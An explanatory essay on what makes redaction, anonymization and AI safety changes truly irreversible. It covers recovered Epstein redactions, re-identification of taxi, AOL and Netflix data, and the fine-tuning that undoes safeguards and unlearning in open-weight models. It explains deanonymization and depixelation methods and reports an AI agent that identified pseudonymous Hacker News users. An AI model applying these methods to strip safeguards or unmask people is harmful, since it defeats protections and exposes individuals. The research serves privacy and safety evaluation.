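# Lessons from broken anonymization and redaction for claims that AI safeguards cannot be undone

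## What it means for a change to be irreversible

Organizations often alter documents, images or records before releasing them, so that readers cannot learn a name, a face or an account number that the original contained. Redaction hides part of a document or image, while anonymization strips a set of records of whatever ties each one to a person. Developers of AI models alter their products for a related reason, such as to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon. In December 2025, social media users recovered blacked-out allegations from a court filing about the financier Jeffrey Epstein by copying the black bars and pasting them into a new document, as Cohen reported in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for building protections into a language model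 that adversaries "cannot remove" even after hundreds of steps of further training. Both cases raise the question of what it means to say that nobody can undo a change, and what would show that the claim is true.

### Many-to-one changes

A change *f* loses information if it is many-to-one, meaning that at least two different originals, *x* and *x*′, give the same released version, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′). For example, rounding to the nearest thousand turns both 4,900 and 5,210 into 5,000, and a reader who sees only the 5,000 cannot tell which it was. Painting a solid black rectangle over a word in a flat image is more drastic, since every word that fits under the rectangle leaves the same picture. Whoever redacted the Epstein filing instead placed a bar over text that stayed in the file, so the words were not lost.

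An attacker can sometimes reverse a many-to-one change, because they rarely have to consider every conceivable original. They start from a candidate set, the possible originals that they have to choose between, and whether they can identify the right one depends on how many members of that set lead to the released result. Suppose the rounded 5,000 is a monthly salary, and the employer pays on a published scale with steps at 4,300, 4,900 and 5,600. Only 4,900 rounds to 5,000, so the attacker knows the exact salary. They find it by rounding each candidate and keeping the one that matches, so they don't need a way to run the rounding backwards. People have read some pixelated text in the same way.

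The pay scale in this example is side information, meaning whatever an attacker knows from sources other than the release. The person who makes the release usually cannot list all of it, and more appears every year. The attacker also doesn't always need to narrow the possibilities to a single original. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, imagine an analyst who knows that a patient, Alice, matches one of ten records in a medical database with names removed. If all ten records show liver cancer, the analyst learns her diagnosis without finding out which record is hers. If nine of them do, the analyst still learns that she very likely has it.

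### Gone, too costly, or not yet extracted

People use "irreversible" for at least three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The strongest claim of irreversibility is that the information is gone. Every candidate original would then have been equally likely to produce the release, so an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, whatever else they knew about the original. The mutual information between original and release (how much knowing one tells you about the other) would be zero. Establishing this takes an argument about the procedure, covering what went in, what came out, and whether anyone kept a copy or a key. Failed attacks are neither enough to establish the claim nor needed once there is a sound proof.

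A weaker claim is that the information is still there but costs too much to extract. An encrypted file is the standard case. It contains everything the original did, and anyone with the key can read it. So the claim only makes sense for a stated attacker with a stated budget, and it needs a lower bound on the cost of the *cheapest* attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write this down for AI models. They define an attack's recovery time as the number of training updates it needs before the model's error on the forbidden task drops below a chosen threshold. A guarantee *B* against a whole family of attacks must then satisfy

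*B* ≤ the smallest recovery time of any attack in the family.

Each attack that someone tries and times gives an upper bound on the effort needed to undo a safeguard, since an easier attack may exist. A claim that the safeguard is hard to undo needs a lower bound. The 2024 promise about "hundreds of steps" is a claim of this kind, and its support came from trying attacks. A follow-up, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used several case studies to caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

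Another claim is that nobody has extracted the information yet. This describes only the past, and how much it tells us depends on who tried, with what tools, for how long, and whether we would have heard if they had succeeded. According to Cohen, the Virgin Islands attorney general's office put the faulty Epstein filing on a public docket in February 2021, and it stayed there for almost five years before the copy-and-paste trick went viral. The redactions were insecure that whole time, so the silence was not a sign of security.

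Narayanan and colleagues give reasons to expect that many successful re-identifications (matching a record without a name to the person it describes) go unreported. Journals tend to publish them only when the technique is new, bloggers write up only the interesting cases, and people with bad motives keep their successes to themselves. They also point out that nobody can take back released data, while analysis methods improve and more datasets become public. The absence of known breaks is therefore weaker evidence that data will stay anonymous than that it has stayed anonymous so far.

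### The New York taxi data

In March 2014 Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, asked New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission for its trip records under the state's freedom of information law. Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession* recounts that he dropped off a new hard drive and collected it the next morning with the 2013 records on it. The files gave the time and coordinates of each pickup and drop-off for more than 173 million trips. To let people study the trips without learning who drove them, the commission replaced the driver's licence number and the cab's medallion number (the one on the roof sign) in every row with their hashes.

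A hash function turns any input into a scrambled code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and the function is easy to compute forwards but very hard to run backwards. The commission used MD5, which produces 128-bit codes. Strictly speaking, MD5 is many-to-one, since infinitely many inputs share 2<sup>128</sup> codes. An attacker who knows nothing about the input can't realistically guess it, because making 2<sup>128</sup> guesses at 180,000 a second would take more than 10<sup>25</sup> years. StatsChat's *Slightly too Open Data* (2014) points out that the problem arises when you know a lot about the input but not everything.

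Whong put the files online that June. A Reddit user noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business, and the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan took a look. The driver's code turned out to be the MD5 hash of the single character "0", so the busy driver was a data-entry error. It also told Pandurangan that the commission had hashed the raw numbers with nothing mixed in. What remained was counting:

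- Medallion numbers follow three patterns, such as 5X55, XX555 and XXX555. He put the total at 1,000 × 27² × 26 = 18,954,000, or about 19 million.
- Licence numbers have six digits, or seven digits starting with 5. He put these at about 3 million.

That makes 22 million candidates. Computing all their hashes took less than two minutes and produced a table in which anyone could look up a code and find the number behind it. About ten computers then replaced the codes throughout the dataset within an hour. Public lists connected licence numbers to drivers' names. Pandurangan estimated that anyone could identify the driver of every trip with less than two hours' work, and could then calculate drivers' incomes or infer where they lived.

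The published counts do not quite agree. Gotham Gazette gave two million licence numbers and a total of roughly 24 million, and the three medallion patterns allow exactly 18.3 million combinations instead of 19 million. The differences matter little, because checking an extra million candidates takes about five seconds at Pandurangan's speed. Twenty-two million possibilities amount to a little over 24 bits of uncertainty, and replacing each number with a 128-bit code does not increase that.

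A stronger hash function than MD5 would have failed in the same way. Schneier on Security's *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (2014) attributes the failure to the lack of a salt rather than to the choice of MD5. A salt is a long random string added to each number before hashing. A reader objected in the comments that with so few possible plates, salt would only have slowed the attack. Who is right depends on whether the salt is secret. If it is released with the data, the attacker can add it to each possible number and hash them all as before. If it stays secret, the attacker has to guess the salt as well as the number, which makes the search infeasible.

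Pandurangan suggested either giving each licence and medallion a random number to use throughout the file or encrypting the values with a secret key. These methods support different claims about whether the change can be undone, even though they look interchangeable to a reader of the file. Random numbering removes the licence numbers from the data once the commission destroys its lookup table, whereas encryption leaves them there, protected only while the key stays secret.

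Neither repair would have adequately protected the passengers, even though the commission had never collected their names. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* used photographs of celebrities with cabs whose medallion numbers were visible to find their rides and tips. Random codes would have prevented matching by medallion number. But as Narayanan and colleagues observe, a stalker who watches someone get into a taxi already knows the place and time, and can look up where the ride ended. Repeated trips between a strip club and one address are likely to reveal a customer's home or workplace. In these cases, the identifying information is the trip itself, which the commission had meant to publish.

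### Suppression and removal in AI models

A language model is a program that generates text using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts its training text well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users send requests. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that this developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, change and pass on, and nobody can recall it. As with the taxi data, an attacker can work on it unobserved for as long as they like.

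Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each step uses a few examples to adjust the model's weights slightly, so researchers count an attacker's effort in steps. Developers use safety fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to try to undo either change.

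"Has or shows" covers two very different outcomes. Under suppression, the knowledge no longer appears in normal output, but someone can still recover it from the weights. Under removal, no method can recover it from them. Rosati and colleagues have a toy example in which the difference is easy to see. Take a "model" with a single weight, initially zero, whose output is just that weight. Train it for one step on a secret label *Y*, which is either +1 or −1, and then for *n* steps on harmless examples whose label is 0. With a step size of *η*, the weight ends up at

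*η*(1 − *η*)<sup>*n*</sup> × *Y*.

If *η* is 0.1 and *n* is 100, the output is about 0.0000027 or −0.0000027. A tester who looks only at the size of the output would report that the secret is gone. The harmless training has suppressed the secret almost perfectly but removed none of it, because the sign of the output still gives *Y* exactly.

The review *SoK* (2025) separates unlearning methods that try to remove knowledge by changing the weights from those that only suppress it, which can also act on the prompt, the model's internal activity or its output scores. Aiming for removal does not guarantee it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), which investigates what makes the removal of a behavior "truly irreversible", cites earlier findings that popular kinds of safety fine-tuning change the weights very little and hide dangerous knowledge instead of deleting it. *Frontier Open-Weight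 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes unlearning in similar terms. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from comparisons of methods that better suppression need not mean better removal.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) considers data forgotten if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without it. The survey calls this an open challenge for large models and equates it with a defense that holds even against attackers who have the weights. Equating the two seems hasty, because a model that never saw a given text may have learned the same facts elsewhere, or enough related knowledge to learn them quickly. Rosati and colleagues also consider requiring that no possible decoder can predict the forbidden answers from the model's internal representation any better than someone who knows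 only how common each answer is. Meeting this condition is much harder than defeating one particular probe.

Removing information from a model gives less security than removing it from a document. A reader of a properly redacted page can only study what is there, but someone who holds a model can also train it. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that has no information about the harmful data in its weights, and none about the forbidden answers in the representation they measure, yet regains the behavior in one training step. Roughly, they set the final layer to give the same output for every input and leave the useful features beneath it intact, so a single update can reconnect them. A claim that a change to a model is irreversible therefore has to cover relearning (regaining lost knowledge or behavior through further training) as well as what the weights contain at release.

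Developers do not always distinguish between knowledge that is permanently gone and knowledge that is hard to relearn. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, study co-author Stephen Casper says that a model trained without certain biology texts "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". He is claiming that the knowledge is permanently gone, but the supporting test ran for 10,000 fine-tuning steps, which is evidence about how much training relearning takes.

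## Redacted text and images that were recovered

People usually judge a redaction by looking at the page, but a page can look clean while information about the hidden words remains. Publishers have left behind the words themselves, the average brightness of the pixels that formed them, the exact spacing of the letters around them, and mentions of them elsewhere in the same release. What an attacker can recover, and how certain they can be of it, depends on which of these remains.

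### Text left under the box

A PDF file is a list of drawing instructions. One instruction places letters at a point on the page, and another paints a rectangle. Someone who draws a black box over a name adds a rectangle but leaves the letters in the file, which is why copying and pasting recovered the redacted text in the Epstein filing.

Drawing a box over text without deleting the text is a common redaction mistake. For *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko searched an archive of roughly 10 million US federal court documents for this mistake and found 6,541 names that anyone could copy out, in 710 documents. They also tested 11 redaction programs from the first five pages of web search results, where an ordinary user would find them. PDFescape Online and the default mode of PDFzorro left the text in the file, so someone who used the redaction feature as instructed could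 still publish the name.

The US Justice Department's releases of its Epstein files, required by a 2025 transparency law, made the problem famous. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) sampled the 4,085 PDFs in the department's main release of December 19, 2025, and concluded that their redactions were sound. The redacted text that people were copying came from older court exhibits on the department's website. Wyatt blames the department's past practices for these, but both files he names are exhibits from lawsuits filed by the Virgin Islands government, which supports Cohen's account that the error began there. The department's own work was worse in the much larger release of January 30, 2026. According to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*, Associated Press reporters found redaction boxes in that release that a reader could get past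 by double-clicking.

### Averages left by pixelation and blurring

Pixelation does destroy information. Suppose someone posts a screenshot that includes a four-digit door code, and pixelates the code first. The software works in three steps:

1. It lays a grid over the chosen area, for example with cells of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. It averages the color of the 64 pixels in each cell.
3. It paints the whole cell in that average color.

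If a cell held 16 black pixels (brightness 0) and 48 white ones (brightness 255), the average is 48 × 255 / 64, or about 191, a light gray. About 490 trillion different arrangements of those pixels give the same gray.

As with the rounded salary, the attacker can get around this by testing candidates, and there are only 10,000 door codes from 0000 to 9999. The attacker types each one in the same font and size, pixelates it with the same grid, and measures how much the result differs from the posted picture. The right code should match almost perfectly. The attacker may not know where the grid started relative to the digits, but as Bishop Fox's *Never, Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text* points out, cells of 8 by 8 pixels allow only 64 positions. A computer can easily check the resulting 640,000 pictures.

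Changing one pixel of the original affects only the cell that contains it, so the attacker can work from left to right, trying ten possibilities for the first digit, keeping those that fit, and moving on to the second. This takes about 40 comparisons per grid position instead of 10,000. It would not work on the hashes in the New York taxi data, because changing one character of a licence number changes the whole hash. For longer text, working letter by letter is essential because nobody could try every possible sentence. A cell often straddles two letters, however, and the second letter throws off the match for the first. Bishop Fox's program, Unredacter, deals with this by ignoring the part of each cell that lies beyond the guessed letter. The security company Jumpsec had published a pixelated message as a challenge. Unredacter recovered the text within minutes, and Jumpsec confirmed that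 it was correct.

Larger cells protect better. If a single cell covered the whole door code, 1234 and 4321 would give the same gray because they contain the same amount of ink. An ordinary grayscale picture has only 256 shades, so each shade that occurs would match at least 39 of the 10,000 possible codes on average. The attacker could then only narrow the code down to a short list.

Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, measured how well the attack could recover text. They used a hidden Markov model instead of comparing whole pictures. This statistical method from speech recognition infers a hidden sequence from a sequence of noisy observations. Here the observations were the cell averages in a narrow window that slid across the picture, and the hidden sequence was made up of the characters inside that window.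 They generated 20,000 pictures each of seven-digit account numbers and random email addresses, and took English sentences from an existing collection of about the same size. For each set, they trained the model on 10,000 pictures, tuned it on 5,000 and tested it on the remaining 5,000.

Each result's score is 100% minus its error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the original, divided by the original's length. A score of 93% on a 60-character sentence therefore means about four wrong characters, and anything above 70% is fairly easy to read. When the cells were as large as the font size, the average score for sentences was between 91% and 96% across four fonts and seven sizes. Because the scores are based on characters, they do not show how many pictures the model solved without error.

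Simple guessing and comparing did about as well as the model on clean pictures of account numbers and email addresses. The model did much better on pictures with noise from JPEG compression and on sentences in large cells. Both methods got worse at account numbers as the cells approached the size of the digits.

The same attack works on blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Hill and colleagues first pixelated the blurred picture, which evens out small differences between blurs. With 24-point text, their model stayed above 70% up to a blur radius of 45 pixels, compared with 15 for simple guessing.

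The attacker had some help in these tests, because the training pictures had the same font, size and grid position as the test pictures. Scores dropped quickly when the grid was even slightly out of place. An attacker can get around this by trying every grid position. Hill and colleagues report that they recovered the text from every real example they examined. They did not publish those examples, to protect the people who had posted them, so readers cannot check this result.

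Video gives an attacker more information than a still image. If the camera moves, the pixelation grid falls on a different part of the hidden object in each frame and produces a new set of averages. Positive Security's *Recovering redacted information from pixelated videos* (2022) describes a test on a phone video of a letter with a pixelated bank account number. The method involved tracking the paper's movement, shifting the frames to line them up, and overlaying them. Most of the number became readable, though one digit could have been a 1 or a 7.

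### Letter positions left after the text was deleted

Deleting text and drawing a solid bar in its place can still reveal how wide the text was, because most redaction programs leave the neighboring words where they were. Letters differ in width in most fonts, so the width of the gap narrows down the possible words. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" have exactly the same width, so a gap that wide could hold any of them, but not "cat". Hill and colleagues mention that Naccache and Whelan used this method in 2004, measuring which of a short list of phrases best fitted under a black bar.

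Bland and colleagues found that many files contain a finer clue. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, the letter widths it uses for layout differ slightly from those in the font. Word adds up these differences along each line and, once the total passes a threshold, shifts the next letter to compensate. In 12-point text the threshold is about a two-thousandth of an inch, far too small to see. The letters in a name affect the total, and therefore which later letters on the line are shifted. Those shifts usually remain after someone deletes the name from the PDF.

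To use this, an attacker lays out each candidate name in the same sentence and keeps those that reproduce every position exactly. Bland and colleagues wrote a program that could check about 80,000 candidates a second on an old laptop. To see how much the positions reveal, they simulated redactions of surnames in newspaper text. Identifying a surname requires 13.1 bits of information, accounting for how common each one is.

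| Font (10 point) and layout | Bits revealed, out of 13.1 | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width of gap only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, width of gap only | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Results on real documents were more modest. The detailed counts support a narrower claim than the paper's summary, which refers to "hundreds" of real redactions that the researchers effectively undid. They found 778 redactions vulnerable to this attack in three collections of US government documents. Only eight of these led to a single candidate. For 422, no candidate fitted, often because the dictionary did not contain the name in the right form. The rest led to a shortlist. For documents released under freedom of information law, the typical shortlist had 494 entries, out of a dictionary of about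 seven million.

A shortlist of 494 is still dangerous if the attacker has side information. Someone who knows that the missing name belongs to a member of Congress would probably be left with one person. The eight unique matches also suggest that narrowing the candidates helps, since five of them came from a small set of historical documents where the missing words were countries, nationalities and acronyms, which have few candidates.

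Digits nearly always have the same width, so the gap left by a redacted number reveals only how many digits it had. The door code that is easy to recover from pixelation would be safe from this attack.

To repair a file, Bland and colleagues' software deletes any text left under a box, removes the small shifts in the remaining letters' positions, and rounds the gap up to a multiple of a fixed width. It can also change the whole document to a font whose letters are all the same width. Turning the page into an image only partly hides the gap's width. In their test, about 236,000 names produced 2,017 different gap widths, and about 252 of these could still be told apart in an image at 300 dots per inch.

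### Clues elsewhere in the document

In October 2020 a court released a 2016 deposition of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's former associate, after days of argument over what to redact. The transcript ended with an alphabetical index of its words. The redactors blacked out the sensitive words in the index but left each entry in its alphabetical place with its page numbers. Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* (2020) explains how journalists at Slate used it. One hidden word came between "airport" and "alcohol", another came between "depth" and "describe", and the two appeared next to each other on four pages. Together with the context, this identified the lawyer Alan Dershowitz. A hidden word between "clients" and "clock" was "Clinton", which the redactors had left visible on one page. They had also left "Andrews" visible in a law firm's street address, which helped reveal the redacted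 references to Prince Andrew.

In *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition*, Schneier (2020) wrote that the technique used on the deposition was new as far as he knew, then added that people had used a similar one on the Dead Sea Scrolls in 1991. Scholars who controlled access to the unpublished scrolls had released a concordance, which lists every word with its location, and others used it to reconstruct the text.

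The Epstein files had the same weakness on a far larger scale, because they contained many copies of the same material. The Standard cites reporters who repeatedly found a name hidden in one copy of a file and visible in another. Associated Press' *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in* describes police reports that named victims and had no redactions. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, put the errors at about 0.001% of the material. Even if that is right, a low error rate gives little protection, because one exposed copy reveals the name hidden in the other copies.

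DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reported that some of these errors were still online six months later. The department had blacked out a survivor's name everywhere in one transcript except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. It had also removed a caller's phone number from a recording but published the full recording in the same set of files. In November 2026, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the administration for botching the release, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

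Adding redactions after a file is published can draw attention to what they hide. DW compared the files on the department's website with copies that volunteers had saved in the first days, and could identify the ones the department had since redacted further. Anyone with both versions can use the same comparison to find the passages the department considered sensitive. Positive Security warns that an attacker could do this with television documentaries by automatically saving each new video and comparing it with any later version.

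### Telling recovery from invention

Software can also produce a convincing reconstruction that is wrong. PULSE, which researchers at Duke University released in 2020, takes a low-resolution picture of a face and searches the faces that an image-generating model can produce for one that shrinks to almost the same pixels. It can turn a 16-by-16-pixel image into a 1,024-by-1,024 one, producing 4,096 pixels for each one it receives. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

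Much like the attack on the door code, PULSE guesses and compares, and its wrong face passes the comparison. A match therefore proves little by itself. The attacker also has to know that no other candidate matches and that the true original was among the candidates. With the door code, they can check both by trying all 10,000 possibilities. PULSE stops at one face that fits, without counting the others that would fit equally well. It can also only find faces that its model tends to draw, so the true face may not be among its candidates.

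Face recognition software can still identify people in pixelated photographs, as Newton, Sweeney and Malin showed in work that Hill and colleagues cite. An attacker who knows that the person is one of 50 employees, and has photographs of all of them, can pixelate each photograph and compare it with the pixelated image, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown face.

Bland and colleagues tested their method for recovering redacted names on two court documents in which they could see the hidden name. In one, 24 surnames fitted the gap, and the real one was the 14th most common of them. The shortlist included the right name, but an attacker who picked the most common one would have identified the wrong person.

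A shortlist can also omit the real name. In court files with readable text under the boxes, only about 28% of the names had a form that the dictionary covered. Yet about 45% of the redactions in the government files matched at least one entry. The researchers infer that in roughly 17% of cases the program returned names that did not include the real one. They advise using the method to rule names out.

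The hidden Markov model carries a similar risk. If one cell covers two letters, "qu" and "uq" give the same average, and the model outputs "qu" because that order is normal in English. This is usually right for ordinary sentences, which explains why the model could recover them from cells too large for simple guessing. But nothing in the picture supports the choice, so the model could get an unusual surname or a random password wrong, and the output would look just as convincing.

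The best evidence that a redacted image was recovered correctly is a check that does not depend on the image. Positive Security recounts how two researchers pieced together a blurred code from French television that contained the key to some cryptocurrency, then used the key to collect the money, which a wrong key would not have allowed. The check digit in a card number is weaker evidence, because one random guess in ten will pass. When Positive Security tried the video method on a car's number plate in a documentary, the result looked like either "J 1354" or "J 1314", and without the original footage there was no way to tell which, if either, was right.

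### Why a blank of fixed size holds

If the person with the door code had replaced it with "REDACTED" before taking the screenshot, all 10,000 possible codes would produce the same image, so comparing candidates with that image would not rule any out.

The replacement has to be the same size whatever it replaces. A bar as long as the hidden word reveals the word's length, and according to Bland and colleagues' figures, knowing only the number of letters cuts a list of about 150,000 American surnames roughly sevenfold. Hill and colleagues recommend putting in the placeholder before making a new image of the document. The US National Security Agency similarly advises changing the words in the original Word file before creating the PDF, so that the spacing never reflects the real name.

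Replacing a long name with a short placeholder moves the text after it, and may move the line breaks too. This is a problem for courts and agencies, which Bland and colleagues note are often not allowed to change anything outside the redacted words, because readers need to trust that the rest of the page is authentic.

A fixed-size blank also protects only the place where it appears. Using such blanks throughout the body of the Maxwell transcript would not have stopped Slate's journalists, who used the order of the index entries and their page numbers. To stop them, the redactors would have had to delete the index entries for the hidden words completely or leave out the index.

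## Anonymized records that were matched to people

The journalists who read the index of the Maxwell deposition combined clues that meant little on their own, and attackers match anonymized records to people in much the same way. An organization that anonymizes a database usually deletes the columns that name people and keeps the others, which make the data worth releasing. Very few people share a whole row of the remaining values, even though thousands may share any one of them.

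### Facts that identify people only in combination

In a hypothetical postal area with 10,000 residents, whose ages run evenly from 0 to 79, an attacker who knows only a resident's sex is left with about 5,000 candidates. Adding the year of birth cuts them to about 62, and adding the exact day divides that by 365, so on average only 0.17 other residents match.

There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. A resident is unique if none of the other 9,999 has the same one. If births are spread evenly, the chance of that is

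(1 − 1/58,400)<sup>9,999</sup> ≈ 0.84,

so about 84% of the residents are unique. Cook, in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, simulated a very similar case, with 9,330 people and 78 years of birth, and got between 84.3% and 85.7%.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87% of people in the United States, or 216 million out of 248 million. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle was not certain why the results differed, but suspected it was partly because the 1990 census tables searchable by ZIP code gave ages only in five-year bands.

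The share of people who are unique depends heavily on the size of the area. The formula above gives 84% for an area with 10,000 residents and 55% for one with 35,000. People who are not unique may still match only a few others. When Golle replaced the ZIP code with the much larger county, only 14.8% of Americans were unique, but 43.6% were in a group of five or fewer.

Less precise data protects people much better. Golle found that ZIP code, sex and *year* of birth singled out only 0.2% of the population. Reducing precision works for records that contain a few facts about each person, but it is much less useful for records that contain hundreds.

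### The governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, gave researchers records of the employees' hospital visits. Ohm recounts that the commission deleted names, addresses and social security numbers but left in nearly a hundred other attributes, including ZIP code, birth date and sex (*Broken Promises of Privacy*, 2009). Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe.

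Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. According to Ohm, Sweeney sent the governor's health records to his office.

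The match was less certain than it sounds, because the list left out almost half of the city's population, which Barth-Jones (2012) put at about 99,000 in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. The hospital record could have belonged to an unlisted man with the same birth date and ZIP code as Weld. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and Barth-Jones used that number to calculate only a 62% chance that no other man of Weld's age there shared his birthday.

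News coverage made the match convincing. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and local television showed it repeatedly. Newspapers named the hospital and reported his tests, his discharge the next day and a diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones argues that these details were enough to find the record without the voter list, and that an attacker would rarely know as much about an ordinary patient. Researchers still dispute how typical the case was. But if Barth-Jones is right about how the match worked, deleting birth dates and ZIP codes would not have protected Weld, because the dates and details of his treatment would still have identified him.

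Sweeney's 2002 paper proposed a general way to protect records by making the data less precise. Under *k*-anonymity, the publisher makes the attributes that an attacker might know so coarse that every record shares them with at least *k* − 1 others. The publisher has to decide in advance which attributes those are, which is difficult for a hospital table and close to impossible for a list of everything someone has searched for or watched.

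### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that 650,000 users had made over three months. *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum by AOL's first chief privacy officer, explains that academics had been pressing for such data. AOL removed usernames and the addresses of users' computers, but kept the text of the searches and gave each user a number so researchers could follow one person's searches over time.

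That number let anyone read the searches of user 4417749 together, when a search for landscapers in a small town would otherwise have been one line among millions. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that the searches included one for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, another for homes sold in a particular housing development, and several for people with the last name Arnold. The reporters needed little outside information beyond who lived in the area. They found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers after they read some to her.

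In the days before that article, a few bloggers had defended the release on the grounds that nobody had yet identified anyone, which remained true for less than a week. Ohm notes that one of them complained that a purely theoretical possibility had caused the uproar. iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records* reports that AOL had already withdrawn the data and apologized, but other people had copies by then.

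Deleting the obvious identifiers would have been harder than it looks because, as FPF points out, users search for their own names, addresses and even account numbers. Each person also searches for only a tiny fraction of all possible topics, so two long histories are rarely alike. To make them alike, AOL would have had to replace the searches with very broad categories, which would have made the data useless for most research.

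### Netflix's film ratings

Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers. It removed all customer details and left the film, the rating from one to five, the date, and a number for each subscriber.

Netflix told customers that they probably couldn't find themselves in the data even if they knew all of their own ratings, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the entries. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested both claims. They got the real rating histories of two acquaintances who were in the data, and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

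The attack starts with a few things someone might know about a subscriber, such as that she disliked a certain film in early March. It scores every record in the data by how well it fits those details. Rarely watched films count for more than popular ones because fewer records contain them. Since the score is a sum, a wrong rating or date lowers the right record's score without ruling it out. The attack returns the best match only if it scores well above the second best, and otherwise returns no match.

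Such an attack needs very few facts, because the chances of a coincidence multiply. Suppose a wrong record has a one in ten chance of agreeing with any given fact. Among 480,189 records, about 4,800 would agree with two facts by accident, but the expected number agreeing with eight is 0.005. In the Netflix data, accidental agreement was usually much rarer than one in ten, because it required the same film, a similar rating and a nearby date. Most subscribers' records had no close match among the others.

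Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how much an attacker would need to know:

| What the attacker knows about a subscriber | Share of records identified |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, of which 2 may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

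Even when two ratings were not enough to identify a subscriber, they often brought the attack close. Identification then required, on average, about three more bits of information, roughly enough to pick one person out of eight.

Publishing only a sample of the records did not help much either. A sample could protect people if attackers often mistook a similar record for that of a missing target. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the attack again. When the attacker knew enough of the target's ratings, the attack usually correctly found no match.

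These percentages come from a simulation in which the researchers took the "known" facts from the records themselves and added errors. They show how much an attacker would need to know, but not how often an attacker would know that much. The researchers also tried matching Netflix records to real users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users. Two of them matched a Netflix record. The best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next best for one user and 15 ahead for the other. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most 2.

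Nobody confirmed these two matches as Arnold had confirmed hers, though coincidence is very unlikely to explain gaps of that size. The researchers called the result a proof of concept and did not estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find. For one of the two, the Netflix record added films that suggested his politics, religious views and attitude to gay people, which his public ratings had not revealed.

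### What language models changed

The Netflix attack needed structured data and an algorithm written for the purpose. AOL's searches were free text, so reporters had to read them. Most pseudonymous posts are also free text. Reading through someone's comments for clues was too much work unless the person was an important target, but language models can now do it.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the answers could be checked. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an AI agent (a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself) that could search the web.

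The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

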